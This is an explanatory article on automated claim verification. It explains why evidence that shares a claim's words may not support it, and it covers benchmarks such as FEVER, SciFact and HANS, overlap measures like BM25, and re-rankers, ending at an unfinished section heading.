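# Why evidence that shares a claim's words may not be sufficient, and how near-miss evidence tests claim verifiers

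## Claims, evidence and the three possible verdicts

Claim verification is the task of deciding whether a text gives adequate reason to accept or reject a statement. Researchers first automated it to help journalists deal with misinformation, and they now also use it to check whether the output of large language models agrees with its sources. The model that judges the claim, called a verifier, takes the claim and some evidence and returns one of three labels: SUPPORT, REFUTE, or NEI ("not enough information").

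The evidence usually comes from a search program that looks for text resembling the claim. Such text tends to share the claim's names, its topic and many of its words. When it neither supports nor refutes the claim, it is near-miss evidence. A verifier that treats resemblance as support will accept claims it should leave undecided, and researchers have built test sets of near misses to measure how often this happens.

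### Retrieving and judging

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical system as having two steps. Given a claim and a collection of documents, the system first retrieves the documents it ranks as most relevant, then predicts a label from the claim and those documents. The second step is close to an older task, natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The main difference is that a verifier has to use whatever documents the search retrieved, while in natural language inference somebody has already chosen the passage.

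The search often fails to return the evidence the verifier needs. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, built an early system of this kind for checking claims against Wikipedia. It retrieved the five pages whose wording was most similar to the claim, took the five most similar sentences from them, and used those sentences to classify the claim. It chose the right label for 50.91% of the test claims, but only 31.87% when a SUPPORT or REFUTE label also needed correct evidence to count. So for about 19 claims in every 100, the label was right but the system hadn't found the evidence that annotators had marked, though some of what it found may have been good evidence they missed. In a sample of 961 faulty predictions, the system had retrieved no correct evidence for 58%.

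Systems have improved a lot since, but retrieval is still the weaker step. When Usmanova and colleagues replaced retrieved passages with evidence chosen by annotators, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points across models. So in ordinary use, a verifier will regularly face text that is on topic but does not settle the question.

### A label for a pair

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, write each verification example as a triple (*c*, *E*, *y*), where *c* is the claim, *E* is the set of evidence passages and *y* is the label. The label depends on both *c* and *E*. An invented example illustrates this with the claim "The Harlow Bridge was designed by Ada Brandt" and three passages, each of which is the whole evidence set in its row.

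| Passage | Text | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Ada Brandt drew the plans to which the Harlow Bridge was built." | SUPPORT |
| B | "Ada Brandt spoke at the opening of the Harlow Bridge, which was designed in 1929." | NEI |
| C | "The Harlow Bridge was designed by Carl Voss, not Ada Brandt." | REFUTE |

Passage B is the near miss. It contains both names and the word "designed", but its only information about Brandt is that she spoke at the opening. The last three words of passage C rule out the possibility that Voss and Brandt designed the bridge together.

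Suppose Brandt did design the bridge. The claim is then true, but the correct label on passage B alone is still NEI. If instead Brandt had nothing to do with the plans and passage A came from an unreliable local history, the correct label on passage A would still be SUPPORT. Similarly, Thorne and colleagues avoided the labels TRUE and FALSE because Wikipedia is only one of the sources someone might use to check a claim.

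Adding passages to the set can also change the label. Passages A and B together support the claim because A does so by itself. Sometimes no single passage is enough. One FEVER claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. One Wikipedia page places the riots in Los Angeles County, and another identifies that county as the most populous. The label is NEI with either page alone, but the two together support the claim. Passages A and C contradict each other, and none of the three labels naturally fits a set that contains both.

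Language models make it harder to separate judging a claim from judging a claim-evidence pair, because they learn many facts in training and can recognise a true claim without evidence. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested for this by asking a model for a verdict and the sentences behind it, deleting those sentences, and asking again over several rounds. A model that relied on the evidence should soon have switched to NEI. On FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, kept about 56% of its original accuracy after the first deletion and about 32% after the fourth. Some of the accuracy kept after the first deletion may be legitimate, since a Wikipedia page can support a claim in more than one sentence, but that explanation becomes less plausible with each round.

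Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, went further and withheld all the annotated evidence for 300 real-world claims, leaving only passages that annotators had written for other claims. Their language models, working singly or in a procedure with several roles, still reached a decided verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Pavlíček and colleagues do not count these verdicts as plain errors because some may have matched the facts, but the passages supplied did not justify them.

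### Four benchmarks

Most of the relevant experiments use one of four collections of labelled claims.

FEVER contains 185,445 claims, which annotators wrote by extracting and altering statements from Wikipedia. Other annotators then labelled each claim against Wikipedia and marked the sentences that justified a SUPPORT or REFUTE label.

*Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduces SciFact, a dataset that pairs 1,409 expert-written scientific claims with abstracts from a collection of 5,183. For each SUPPORT or REFUTE label, annotators marked at least one rationale, a minimal group of sentences that justifies the label.

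Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) built *HoVer*, a set of about 26,000 claims that require facts from as many as four Wikipedia articles. They wanted claims that share little wording with some of the necessary articles, so that simple matching would not find those articles.

Unlike the other three, *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) uses claims that people made in public. It contains 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, and annotators recorded web evidence for each one as questions and answers.

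"Not enough information" (NEI) does not mean quite the same thing in all four. In FEVER, annotators chose NEI when nothing they could find in Wikipedia would settle the claim, so the label concerns a whole encyclopaedia, and NEI claims come with no evidence attached. Anyone training a verifier on them has to supply some text, and the choice of text matters a great deal. SciFact is closer to the triple, because it labels pairs of claim and abstract. Wadden and colleagues chose this approach because a verdict on the overall truth of a scientific claim would take a systematic review by a team of experts. They wrote the claims from sentences in which one scientific article cites another, and had annotators read the abstracts of the cited articles. Only 63% of those abstracts contained evidence for or against the claim. The rest came from articles that were plausible places to look, but the abstract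 alone did not settle the claim.

HoVer's final version has no separate NEI label. Annotators started with three labels but could not apply REFUTE and NEI consistently. For example, Jiang and colleagues pair the claim that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director with a sentence about a 2010 film by an English director. The directors' nationalities differ, but Bale could have made another film that year, so the sentence does not refute the claim. In a check of 100 examples, an additional annotator matched the majority label only 63% of the time. Agreement rose to 90% after Jiang and colleagues merged REFUTE and NEI into "not supported". The merged label can still be used to test whether a verifier accepts unsupported claims, but it does not separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that it leaves unresolved.

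AVeriTeC has a fourth verdict, for conflicting evidence and for claims that mislead by leaving out important context. One annotator assembled the questions and answers and chose a verdict. To check the evidence, a second annotator then chose a verdict from the questions and answers alone, without the fact-checking article. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the work, and if they differed again, Schlichtkrull and colleagues dropped the claim.

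### Fine-tuned and prompted verifiers

Verifiers come in two main kinds. The older kind is a fairly small language model that researchers fine-tune, meaning they train it further on labelled examples of the task. In the SciFact baseline, a typical example, Wadden and colleagues joined the selected sentences and the claim into one string, with a separator between them, and passed it through BERT, a model that turns text into lists of numbers. A final layer converted BERT's output into a probability for each of the three labels. Training adjusted the model's weights to raise the probability of the label that the annotators had chosen.

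This procedure doesn't require the model to compare the claim with the evidence, since any regularity that predicts the label will lower the training error. Usmanova and colleagues tested models on ClimateCheck, which pairs climate claims from social media with scientific abstracts. The most accurate was one they had fine-tuned on the claims alone, with an accuracy of 0.618. In HoVer, the label is harder to predict from the claim alone. A model without evidence labelled 63.7% of claims correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and a model with all the necessary evidence labelled 81.2% correctly.

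The second kind is a large language model that receives a prompt containing the claim, the evidence and a request for a label. The prompt may also include a handful of worked examples (few-shot) or none (zero-shot). Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so the model cannot pick up the peculiarities of one benchmark's training set, although it does draw on facts memorized in earlier training. Prompting had become the usual choice by the time of the contest reported in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Of 15 teams that described their systems, 12 used large language models for the verdict and three used BERT or a close relative.

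*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on examples from 14 benchmarks, using two labels instead of three. The fine-tuned verifier, MiniCheck, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 35,000 examples. It scored 81.2 out of 100 on macro F1, a measure explained below. A prompted general model of nearly the same size, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 67.2, and the best zero-shot model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 86.0. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved 11 of the 12 language models. Newer models have overtaken these, but the trade-off still matters to anyone with a very large number of claims to check, because training can make a small, cheap model competitive with a much larger one.

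The two kinds overlap, since researchers can fine-tune a large language model too. Deng and colleagues did so with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on FEVER. After ordinary fine-tuning, in which every training claim came with its evidence, the model kept about 89% of its accuracy when they deleted the sentences it had cited, up from 56% before fine-tuning. When they added copies of the same training examples with the evidence removed and NEI as the correct answer, the figure fell to about 1%, apparently because these copies taught the model to abstain, which ordinary fine-tuning had not.

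### Counting the errors

Suppose a verifier labels 100 pairs of claim and evidence, with these invented results. Rows show the correct label, and columns show the label the verifier assigned.

| Correct label | SUPPORT | REFUTE | NEI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORT | 36 | 0 | 4 | 40 |
| REFUTE | 2 | 16 | 2 | 20 |
| NEI | 12 | 4 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 20 | 30 | 100 |

The verifier is right on 36 + 16 + 24 = 76 pairs, an accuracy of 76%. Accuracy doesn't show which labels the verifier gets wrong, so researchers also score each label separately.

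Precision is the share of the verifier's uses of a label that are correct. It chose NEI 30 times and was right 24 times, so its NEI precision is 24/30 = 0.80. Recall is the share of the pairs truly belonging to a label that the verifier finds. There are 40 true NEI pairs and it found 24, so its NEI recall is 24/40 = 0.60. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

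For NEI this gives 2 × 0.80 × 0.60 / 1.40, or about 0.69. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a verifier must do well on both to get a high F1. The F1 scores for SUPPORT and REFUTE are both 0.80. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the labels, about 0.76 in this case, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

The false support rate is the share of true NEI pairs that the verifier labels SUPPORT, here 12/40 = 0.30. The verifier labels another four of the 40 REFUTE, so the false refute rate is 0.10. These two rates and NEI recall always add up to 1. Qiu and colleagues report all three for test sets made up entirely of insufficient evidence, where macro F1 is not very informative.

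A low false support rate does not by itself show that a verifier is good. A verifier that answered NEI to all 100 pairs would be useless, yet it would have a false support rate of zero and an NEI recall of 1. Its NEI precision would be 0.40 and its NEI-F1 about 0.57, not far below the 0.69 of the verifier in the table.

False support matters because it leaves readers believing that a source backs a claim when it does not, and few readers will open the source to check. The problem is common in AI search and research systems, where *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2025) found citation accuracy of only 40% to 80%. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) describes the same problem in law, where a citation refers to a real case that does not support the proposition at issue.

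## What lexical overlap measures, and why it often accompanies support

Lexical overlap is the vocabulary that a claim and a passage share, including names. To measure it, researchers usually drop function words such as "the" and "by" and compare the remaining content words. They often also reduce related forms to a common stem, so that "treat" matches "treatment".

### Counting shared words

If *Q* is the set of content words in the claim and *D* is the set in the passage, the simplest measures are:

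- overlap count = |*Q* ∩ *D*|, the number of words that occur in both
- coverage = |*Q* ∩ *D*| / |*Q*|, the share of the claim's words that also occur in the passage
- Jaccard similarity = |*Q* ∩ *D*| / |*Q* ∪ *D*|, the shared words as a fraction of all the distinct words in the two texts

The claim "The Harlow Bridge was designed by Ada Brandt" has five content words: Harlow, Bridge, designed, Ada and Brandt. Passage A ("Ada Brandt drew the plans to which the Harlow Bridge was built") has seven, and four of them are in the claim. The two texts have eight distinct content words between them, so coverage is 4/5 = 0.80 and Jaccard similarity is 4/8 = 0.50. The same arithmetic for the other two passages gives:

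| Passage | Correct label | Overlap count | Coverage | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Brandt drew the plans) | SUPPORT | 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| B (Brandt spoke at the opening) | NEI | 5 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| C (Voss designed it, not Brandt) | REFUTE | 5 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The only passage that supports the claim scores lowest on every measure because it paraphrases "designed". Passage C has the highest Jaccard similarity, although it contradicts the claim. Most lists of function words include "not", so the content words of passage C are just Harlow, Bridge, designed, Carl, Voss, Ada and Brandt, and nobody could tell from those who designed the bridge.

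The measures also treat length differently. Adding text to a passage can raise its coverage but never lower it, so a long encyclopaedia article will have high coverage of most claims about its subject, true or false. Jaccard similarity falls with every new word that is not in the claim, so it penalises long passages even when one of their sentences shows whether the claim is true.

### The BM25 formula

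Coverage and Jaccard similarity count every word equally, but a shared surname says more about a passage's subject than a shared "designed". BM25, a ranking formula that Stephen Robertson, Karen Spärck Jones and others developed from the 1970s to the 1990s, gives rare words more weight. It also takes account of how often each word occurs and how long the passage is. Published versions differ slightly. The one in Lucene, an open-source search library, appears in *Understanding Scanned Receipts* (2020) as:

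score(*D*, *Q*) = Σ IDF(*q*) × *f* × (*k*₁ + 1) / (*f* + *k*₁ × (1 − *b* + *b* × *L* / *L*avg))

IDF(*q*) = ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5))

The sum runs over the words *q* of the claim. The inverse document frequency (IDF) measures how rare *q* is in the collection, where *N* is the number of passages and *n* is the number that contain *q*. The rest of the formula depends on *f*, the number of times *q* occurs in the passage, and on *L*, the passage's length in words, compared with the average length *L*avg. If *f* is zero, *q* adds nothing to the sum.

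The constant *k*₁ controls how much repeating a word adds to the score. With a typical *k*₁ of 1.2, a word that occurs twice in a passage of average length counts 1.375 times as much as it would if it occurred once, and further repetition can never raise this above 2.2 times. The constant *b*, typically 0.75, sets how strongly the formula penalises long passages.

We will score passage B using invented figures. Suppose the collection has a million passages with an average length of 15 words, and the claim's words are distributed as follows.

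| Word | Passages containing it | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt | 100 | 9.2 |
| Harlow | 200 | 8.5 |
| Ada | 1,000 | 6.9 |
| bridge | 10,000 | 4.6 |
| designed | 20,000 | 3.9 |

Passage B has 15 words and contains each of the five once. The second part of the formula is therefore 1 × 2.2 / (1 + 1.2) = 1 for every word, and the score is the sum of the IDFs, 9.2 + 8.5 + 6.9 + 4.6 + 3.9 = 33.1. "Ada", "Brandt" and "Harlow" supply about three quarters of it. "Designed", which expresses the relation that the claim asserts, supplies only 12%. A passage of the same length about who designed another bridge would score 8.5, less than a passage whose only shared word was "Brandt".

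Passages A and C are a little shorter than average, which raises their scores slightly, to 31.8 and 37.2. So BM25 also ranks the supporting passage last.

Weighting rare names heavily makes sense for a search engine, because almost none of the million passages relate to Ada Brandt or the Harlow Bridge, and the names are the quickest way to exclude the irrelevant ones. But once all the remaining candidates contain both names, the names can't separate them any further. The verdict then depends on the information in each passage about the bridge's design, and BM25 gives that little weight, or none if the passage uses different words from the claim.

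### Why overlap is a reasonable cue

The Harlow passages are designed to make these measures give wrong results, but on ordinary data, overlap and support tend to go together. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) reports that in FEVER, the average token overlap between claim and evidence is 69% for supported claims, 59% for refuted claims and 54% for NEI claims. Tokens are the words or word fragments into which a program splits a text.

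The order probably reflects how annotators wrote the claims. Many supported claims restate a Wikipedia sentence, while a refuted claim has to change something in it. The NEI figure is harder to interpret because it depends on the text someone chose to pair with those claims. Averages also don't show how much the three groups' scores overlap, and a gap of 15 points could leave many claims on the wrong side of any threshold. Atanasova and colleagues, who later deleted parts of the evidence to test whether verifiers detected the omissions, warn that models trained on FEVER may learn from the lexical overlap itself. They note that, for this reason, the makers of a later dataset, VitaminC, told annotators to avoid reusing the evidence's words.

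A similar pattern appears in text that nobody wrote for a benchmark. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro medical, economic and general questions and collected 11,943 claims for which it cited a YouTube video. Three language models judged each claim against the video's transcript, title and description. They found 3.7% to 18.7% of the claims unsupported, depending on the model and the subject.

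Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello computed each claim's noun overlap, the share of its noun phrases that occur word for word in the video's text. This is in effect coverage restricted to nouns. They fitted a separate regression for each combination of three judges and three subjects, and in all nine, claims with higher noun overlap were significantly more likely to have support. The coefficients ranged from −1.6 to −3.1, so with the other measured features held equal, the odds that a claim lacks support are roughly 5 to 21 times lower when all its noun phrases occur in the source than when none do.

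Noun overlap still leaves most of the outcome unexplained. With all the features included, the regressions' pseudo-*R*², a rough measure of how well a model fits, was between 0.05 and 0.20. The result may also be partly circular, because the judges were language models and may favour claims that repeat the source's words. In checks on about 200 claims, the judges agreed with human annotators 80% to 95% of the time, so this bias is unlikely to explain the whole association, though it may explain some individual verdicts. According to one video's transcript, nail changes become less *frequent* from the thumb to the other fingers. Gemini's claim, in nearly the same words, was that they become less *severe*. Two judges rejected the claim and the third accepted it.

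Overlap is more informative in FEVER and the audit than it would otherwise be because, in both, the claim largely came from the text. An annotator or model that rewrites a source faithfully tends to keep its nouns, while one that adds something foreign to the source tends to introduce new ones. When someone checks a claim from elsewhere, a search program picks the text because it resembles the claim, so a high overlap is partly a product of the search.

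### How much do benchmarks require beyond matching?

If overlap accompanies support in most labelled data, a verifier might score well by finding a passage that repeats the claim. To investigate this, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, prompted GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step about 30,400 examples from LLMAggreFact, a collection of nine datasets. They kept the 24,100 reasoning traces that ended in the correct label, read a sample of 1,000, and sorted the reasoning into six patterns.

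Direct matching was by far the most common approach. The model quotes or paraphrases a part of the document that explicitly supports or contradicts the claim. In one example, the claim appears in the document verbatim. Combining several pieces of information was much rarer overall, although about half the examples from one dataset of news summaries required it. Checking a claim step by step was the rarest, at no more than about 0.9% of examples in any dataset. The published count for direct matching, 27,988, is larger than the number of traces, so it can't be read as a percentage of them.

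Direct matching is also broader than lexical overlap. "Drew the plans to which the bridge was built" directly matches "designed the bridge", but a program that counted shared words would miss the match. The traces show that a single explicit statement can settle most of these examples, but not that counting shared words would be enough to find that statement.

Rao and Callison-Burch then trained a small verifier with 1 billion parameters on the traces and classified its mistakes. On LLMAggreFact the most common kind was lexical overlap bias, meaning that the verifier accepted a claim because of its similar wording. This happened in 5.3% of all examples, followed by failures to combine information from several sentences, at 4.6%. The picture was different on SciFact. There 41.4% of the errors came from excessive caution, with the verifier rejecting claims unless the abstract spelled out every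 part of them, and another 32.8% involved negation or time. On mathematical claims, 43.2% of errors were failures of arithmetic. (The LLMAggreFact figures are shares of all examples and the others are shares of errors, so their sizes can't be compared directly.)

Relying on surface wording can also lead a verifier to reject a claim it should accept. Rao and Callison-Burch pair the claim that water boils at 100°C with a document that gives the boiling point as 212°F, which is the same temperature. MiniCheck rejected the claim, while their small verifier converted the units and accepted it. They attribute MiniCheck's mistake to the absence of "100°C" from the document. That is plausible, but one example can't establish it. The small verifier's reasoning also contains an error, since it first equates 100°C with 100°F before giving the correct conversion.

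The distribution of patterns deserves only limited weight. All the traces came from one small model, and much stronger models have since appeared. Rao and Callison-Burch dropped every trace that ended in the wrong label, which was about a fifth of the examples. These were probably harder than average, so the remaining traces may overstate how often direct matching is enough. A written chain of reasoning also may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The error categories have a similar weakness, because a person who sees similar wording in a wrongly accepted claim can't tell from that alone whether the wording caused the error.

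### HANS and the overlap shortcut

An experiment that holds overlap constant can better isolate the cause. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did this for natural language inference, in which a model judges whether a premise entails a hypothesis. They suspected that models had learned to answer "yes" whenever the premise contained all the words of the hypothesis.

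Their suspicion rested on MNLI, a large training set for this task, in which they found 2,158 examples where this rule gives the right answer and only 261 where it fails. A model that followed the rule would be right about 89% of the time whenever it applied. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model could handle those by learning a separate rule about "not" while still following the first one.

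McCoy and colleagues generated a test set called HANS from sentence templates. Every hypothesis consists entirely of words from its premise, so its coverage is always 1.0, but only half the premises entail their hypotheses. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. HANS has 30,000 pairs, split equally among three kinds of overlap. In the first, the shared words can appear in any order. In the second, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, as when "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced". In the third, the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit within the premise, such as "the artist slept" in "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

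"Right for the Wrong Reasons" reports results for four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, which was then one of the best available. All four did well on MNLI's own test set, and on HANS they were nearly always right when the answer was "yes". When the answer was "no", their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is what one would expect of models that had learned the shortcut, but BERT did more than count shared words. A model that only checked for shared words would get every "no" case wrong. BERT got none right when the subject and object were swapped, but 39% right when the premise joined two people with "and" (as in "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not entail "The actor saw the doctor"), and 49% when the hypothesis came from inside an "if" clause. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data reduced the problem,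 which suggests that much of it came from the scarcity of counterexamples in MNLI.

HANS is now mainly of historical interest. The four models tested on it are long out of date, and its short, artificial sentences are unlike retrieved evidence. But because of HANS, researchers now routinely suspect the overlap shortcut when a model does well on a benchmark and badly elsewhere.

### Why the cue weakens after retrieval

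A cue can be reliable in a balanced test set and unreliable in a search, even if it is no weaker in itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that overlap is high in 80% of the passages that support a claim and in 5% of all other passages. If *p* is the share of passages that support the claim, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a passage with high overlap supports it:

P(support | high overlap) = 0.80*p* / (0.80*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*))

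When the two kinds of passage are equally common, *p* = 0.5 and the result is 0.40 / 0.425, or 94%. When one passage in 100 supports the claim, the result is 0.008 / 0.0575, or 14%. It falls because other passages now outnumber supporting ones 99 to 1, even though high overlap is still 16 times as common among supporting passages as among the others.

In an example pool of 10,000 passages, 100 support the claim, and 80 of those have high overlap. Of the other 9,900, 5% (495) also have high overlap. A search that returned every high-overlap passage would return 575 and raise the share of supporting passages from 1% to 14%. But all 575 have high overlap, so a verifier can't use overlap to separate the 80 that support the claim from the 495 that don't. A verifier that had learned from balanced examples that high overlap means support 94% of the time, and kept applying that rule, would accept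 all 575 and be wrong about 86% of them.

Actual search results are less uniform than this. Even near the top of a ranking, some passages share more words than others, and modern search programs also measure similarity in meaning. But a search that selects more strictly for overlap leaves the verifier less variation in overlap to use.

### Do better rankers escape the problem?

Many systems use a language model to reorder the passages found by a less computationally intensive search. These re-rankers require far more computation than BM25, but people generally assume they are worth using because they respond to meaning as well as words. In *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities*, Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on six re-rankers, including GPT-4o and the open model BGE, with BM25 as the baseline.

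They used three datasets. Natural Questions (NQ) pairs questions typed into a search engine with Wikipedia paragraphs. LitQA2 has questions about biomedical papers. DRUID pairs claims that fact-checkers have investigated with passages from the web. A DRUID passage is correct if annotators found that it contained enough information to support or refute the claim. The scores below are the share of questions or claims for which the top-ranked passage was correct.

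| Dataset | Passages per question (average) | Correct passages | BM25 | Range of the six re-rankers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 16 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.56–0.85 |
| LitQA2 | 145 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50–0.78 |
| DRUID | 4 | about 2 | 0.66 | 0.65–0.73 |

Word overlap can be useful for finding the right passage in an unfiltered collection. On LitQA2, BM25 ranked the right paragraph first two thirds of the time, out of 145 on average. It scored about the same on DRUID, where a random choice would be right about half the time. A search and a re-ranker (one of the six tested) had already selected DRUID's passages, so this is roughly what one would expect if overlap could then do little more to separate right passages from wrong ones. The comparison is only suggestive because the datasets differ in other ways, including the untidiness of web text.

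The expensive models did little better than BM25 on DRUID, and one did slightly worse. Their rankings also agreed with BM25's more often than with the annotators' labels, which was not the case on NQ or LitQA2.

To find out when re-rankers fail, Hagström and colleagues defined a separation score for each question:

*D* = (highest BM25 score among the correct passages) − (highest BM25 score among the others)

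*D* is negative when some incorrect passage resembles the question more than any correct one does. If passages A and B were the only candidates for the Harlow claim, *D* would be 31.8 − 33.1 = −1.3. On DRUID, *D* was below −0.5 for 20% of the claims. BGE ranked a correct passage first for only 24% of these, compared with 85% of the rest. The six re-rankers scored between 10% and 34% on this group, where BM25 necessarily scores zero. With the same split, BGE scored 31% and 85% on NQ, and 47% and 92% on LitQA2.

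One of the difficult claims says that George Washington called government "a dangerous servant and a fearful master". The correct passage, "There is no record of Washington ever making this statement", shares almost no words with the claim except his name. The passage that BM25 ranked higher repeats the quotation at length and discusses a similar 1562 proverb about water, but doesn't settle whether Washington said it.

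This example also shows why a low separation score doesn't isolate the effect of overlap. In the correct passage, it's unclear what "this statement" refers to, so a re-ranker might rank the passage low for lack of context. Hagström and colleagues found many such passages among the low-scoring examples, along with many distractors that repeat the question's words. They acknowledge that none of the three datasets was designed to test a preference for similar wording.

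Part of the problem may be that the re-rankers, by default, received only the claim and ranked passages by relevance to it. A passage that discusses a quotation at length *is* relevant. When Hagström and colleagues changed the query to ask whether the claim was accurate, and added who had made it, GPT-4o's score on DRUID rose from 0.73 to 0.83, and its rankings agreed with the annotators more often than with BM25. The other re-rankers gained less. A poor ranking also doesn't necessarily lead to false support, because a verifier that received the wrong passage could still answer NEI.

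### Ranking by what a verifier can use

Another remedy is to train the ranker to score text by its value as evidence rather than its relevance. Deng, Wang and Stevenson (2025) did this for scientific claims in *+VeriRel*. They illustrate the difference with the claim that ibuprofen is frequently used to treat headaches in COVID-19 patients. A statement that ibuprofen can treat headaches is relevant but does not settle whether the claim is true. They count as evidence a statement that paracetamol is the most common medicine for any COVID-19 symptom, even though it shares fewer of the claim's words. This is debatable, since ibuprofen could be used frequently without being the most common choice.

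Near misses in the results can substantially reduce fact-checking performance. Deng, Wang and Stevenson cite an experiment by Sauchuk and colleagues in which adding one relevant but uninformative document to a perfect set of evidence reduced performance by 17.2%.

Their method starts with a verifier that estimates the probability of each label for a claim and a document. They add the probabilities of SUPPORT and REFUTE, so any document that seems to settle the claim either way scores high, and average this sum with an ordinary relevance score. Running a verifier on every document would be slow, so they train a smaller model to predict the combined score, also using the annotated evidence.

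On SciFact, BM25's top three documents included 48.3% of the annotated evidence. monoT5-3B, a strong existing re-ranker, reached 70.3%, and +VeriRel reached 75.6%. The same training without the verifier's probabilities reached 73.2%, so a little over half of the gain over monoT5-3B came from the additional training. The verifier helped much more on Check-COVID, a set of COVID-19 claims that the model had not trained on, where it raised the figure from 60.1% to 80.4%. On SciFact-Open, which has a far larger collection of abstracts, +VeriRel found slightly less of the evidence in its top three than monoT5-3B did.

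Better ranking improved the final verdicts somewhat. Deng, Wang and Stevenson gave a separate verifier the top three documents from +VeriRel instead of monoT5-3B. Its F1 rose from 65.6 to 70.0 on a version of the SciFact test set that they reconstructed, but only from 72.3 to 72.5 on the official one.

The ranker was trained on the output of a verifier that was often wrong. In the version with the best rankings, only about 41% of the verifier's SUPPORT and REFUTE labels were correct, so even a rough estimate of whether a document settles a claim can improve on relevance alone. But the ranker can also learn the verifier's mistakes. If the verifier gives a high probability of SUPPORT to documents that merely repeat the claim's words, a ranker trained on its output will place those documents higher.

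## What makes evidence sufficient, and which gaps models overlook

Rankers and verifiers both go wrong on text that resembles a claim without settling it. Four relations between a claim and a passage are easy to confuse here, and each has its own test:

- Shared words: count the content words that occur in both.
- Shared topic: ask whether someone reading up on the claim's subject would want the passage.
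- Raised probability: ask whether the claim is more likely given the passage than without it.
- Settling the claim: ask whether the passage could be true while the claim is false, and whether it could be true while the claim is true.

The table applies these tests to "The Harlow Bridge was designed by Ada Brandt". All the passages are invented, and the last two are passages B and A from earlier.

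| Passage | Coverage | Same topic | Raises the probability | Settles the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Harlow & Sons designed a trophy for Ada Brandt, the bridge champion." | 1.00 | No | No | No |
| "The crossing at Harlow opened in 1931 and has two lanes." | 0.20 | Yes | No | No |
| "Ada Brandt spoke at the opening of the Harlow Bridge, which was designed in 1929." | 1.00 | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Ada Brandt drew the plans to which the Harlow Bridge was built." | 0.80 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

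Passage B raises the probability that Brandt designed the bridge, because a bridge's designer is more likely than most people to speak at its opening. Suppose that Brandt is one of 100 engineers who are equally likely to have designed it, that the designer speaks at an opening half the time, and that any other engineer does so 2% of the time. Passage B then raises the probability from 1% to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0198), or about 20%, so the claim is still probably false.

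Evidence is sufficient when, taken alone, it gives adequate reason to accept or reject the whole claim. The two questions in the last test turn this into a label:

| Could the passage be true and the claim false? | Could the passage be true and the claim true? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | SUPPORT |
| Yes | No | REFUTE |
| Yes | Yes | NEI |
| No | No | None of the three |

The bottom row covers evidence that contradicts itself, such as passages A and C together. "Could" has to mean "could reasonably". Passage A could be true and the claim false if Brandt had traced another engineer's design, but if such remote possibilities counted, hardly any text would support any claim.

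### Why overlap is neither enough nor necessary

The argument that overlap can't measure sufficiency has two premises and a conclusion.

1. An overlap score depends only on which words the texts contain, how often they occur and how long the texts are. Reordering the words leaves it unchanged, and so does attaching "designed" to a different object. Adding "not" changes it slightly or not at all.
2. Whether a passage settles a claim can depend on exactly these things: word order, who did what to what, negation, and the scope of words such as "some" and "only".
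3. Two passages can therefore have equal overlap with a claim although one settles it and the other does not.

Passages B and C are a first test. Their overlap counts and coverage are equal, yet C refutes the claim and B leaves it open. Someone could reply that a better measure would separate them, since C has the higher Jaccard similarity and BM25 score. That reply fails for the following pair:

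- "Ada Brandt designed the Harlow Bridge and spoke at the opening of the Mill Road Tunnel."
- "Ada Brandt designed the Mill Road Tunnel and spoke at the opening of the Harlow Bridge."

These sentences consist of the same 16 words, and every measure described so far gives them the same score (32.2 for BM25). The sentence in which Brandt designed the bridge supports the claim, but the one in which she designed the tunnel does not show whether the claim is true.

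High overlap isn't necessary either. "Ada Brandt was the architect of Harlow's only river crossing" supports the claim on any ordinary reading, although it contains neither "bridge" nor "designed". Its coverage (0.60) and BM25 score (28.5) are both lower than the tunnel sentence's.

The conclusion is about scores, but a language model receives the words in order, so it could in principle tell the two tunnel sentences apart every time. A model that relies on word overlap would make mistakes, but only experiments can show how much a given model relies on it.

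### Where to draw the line

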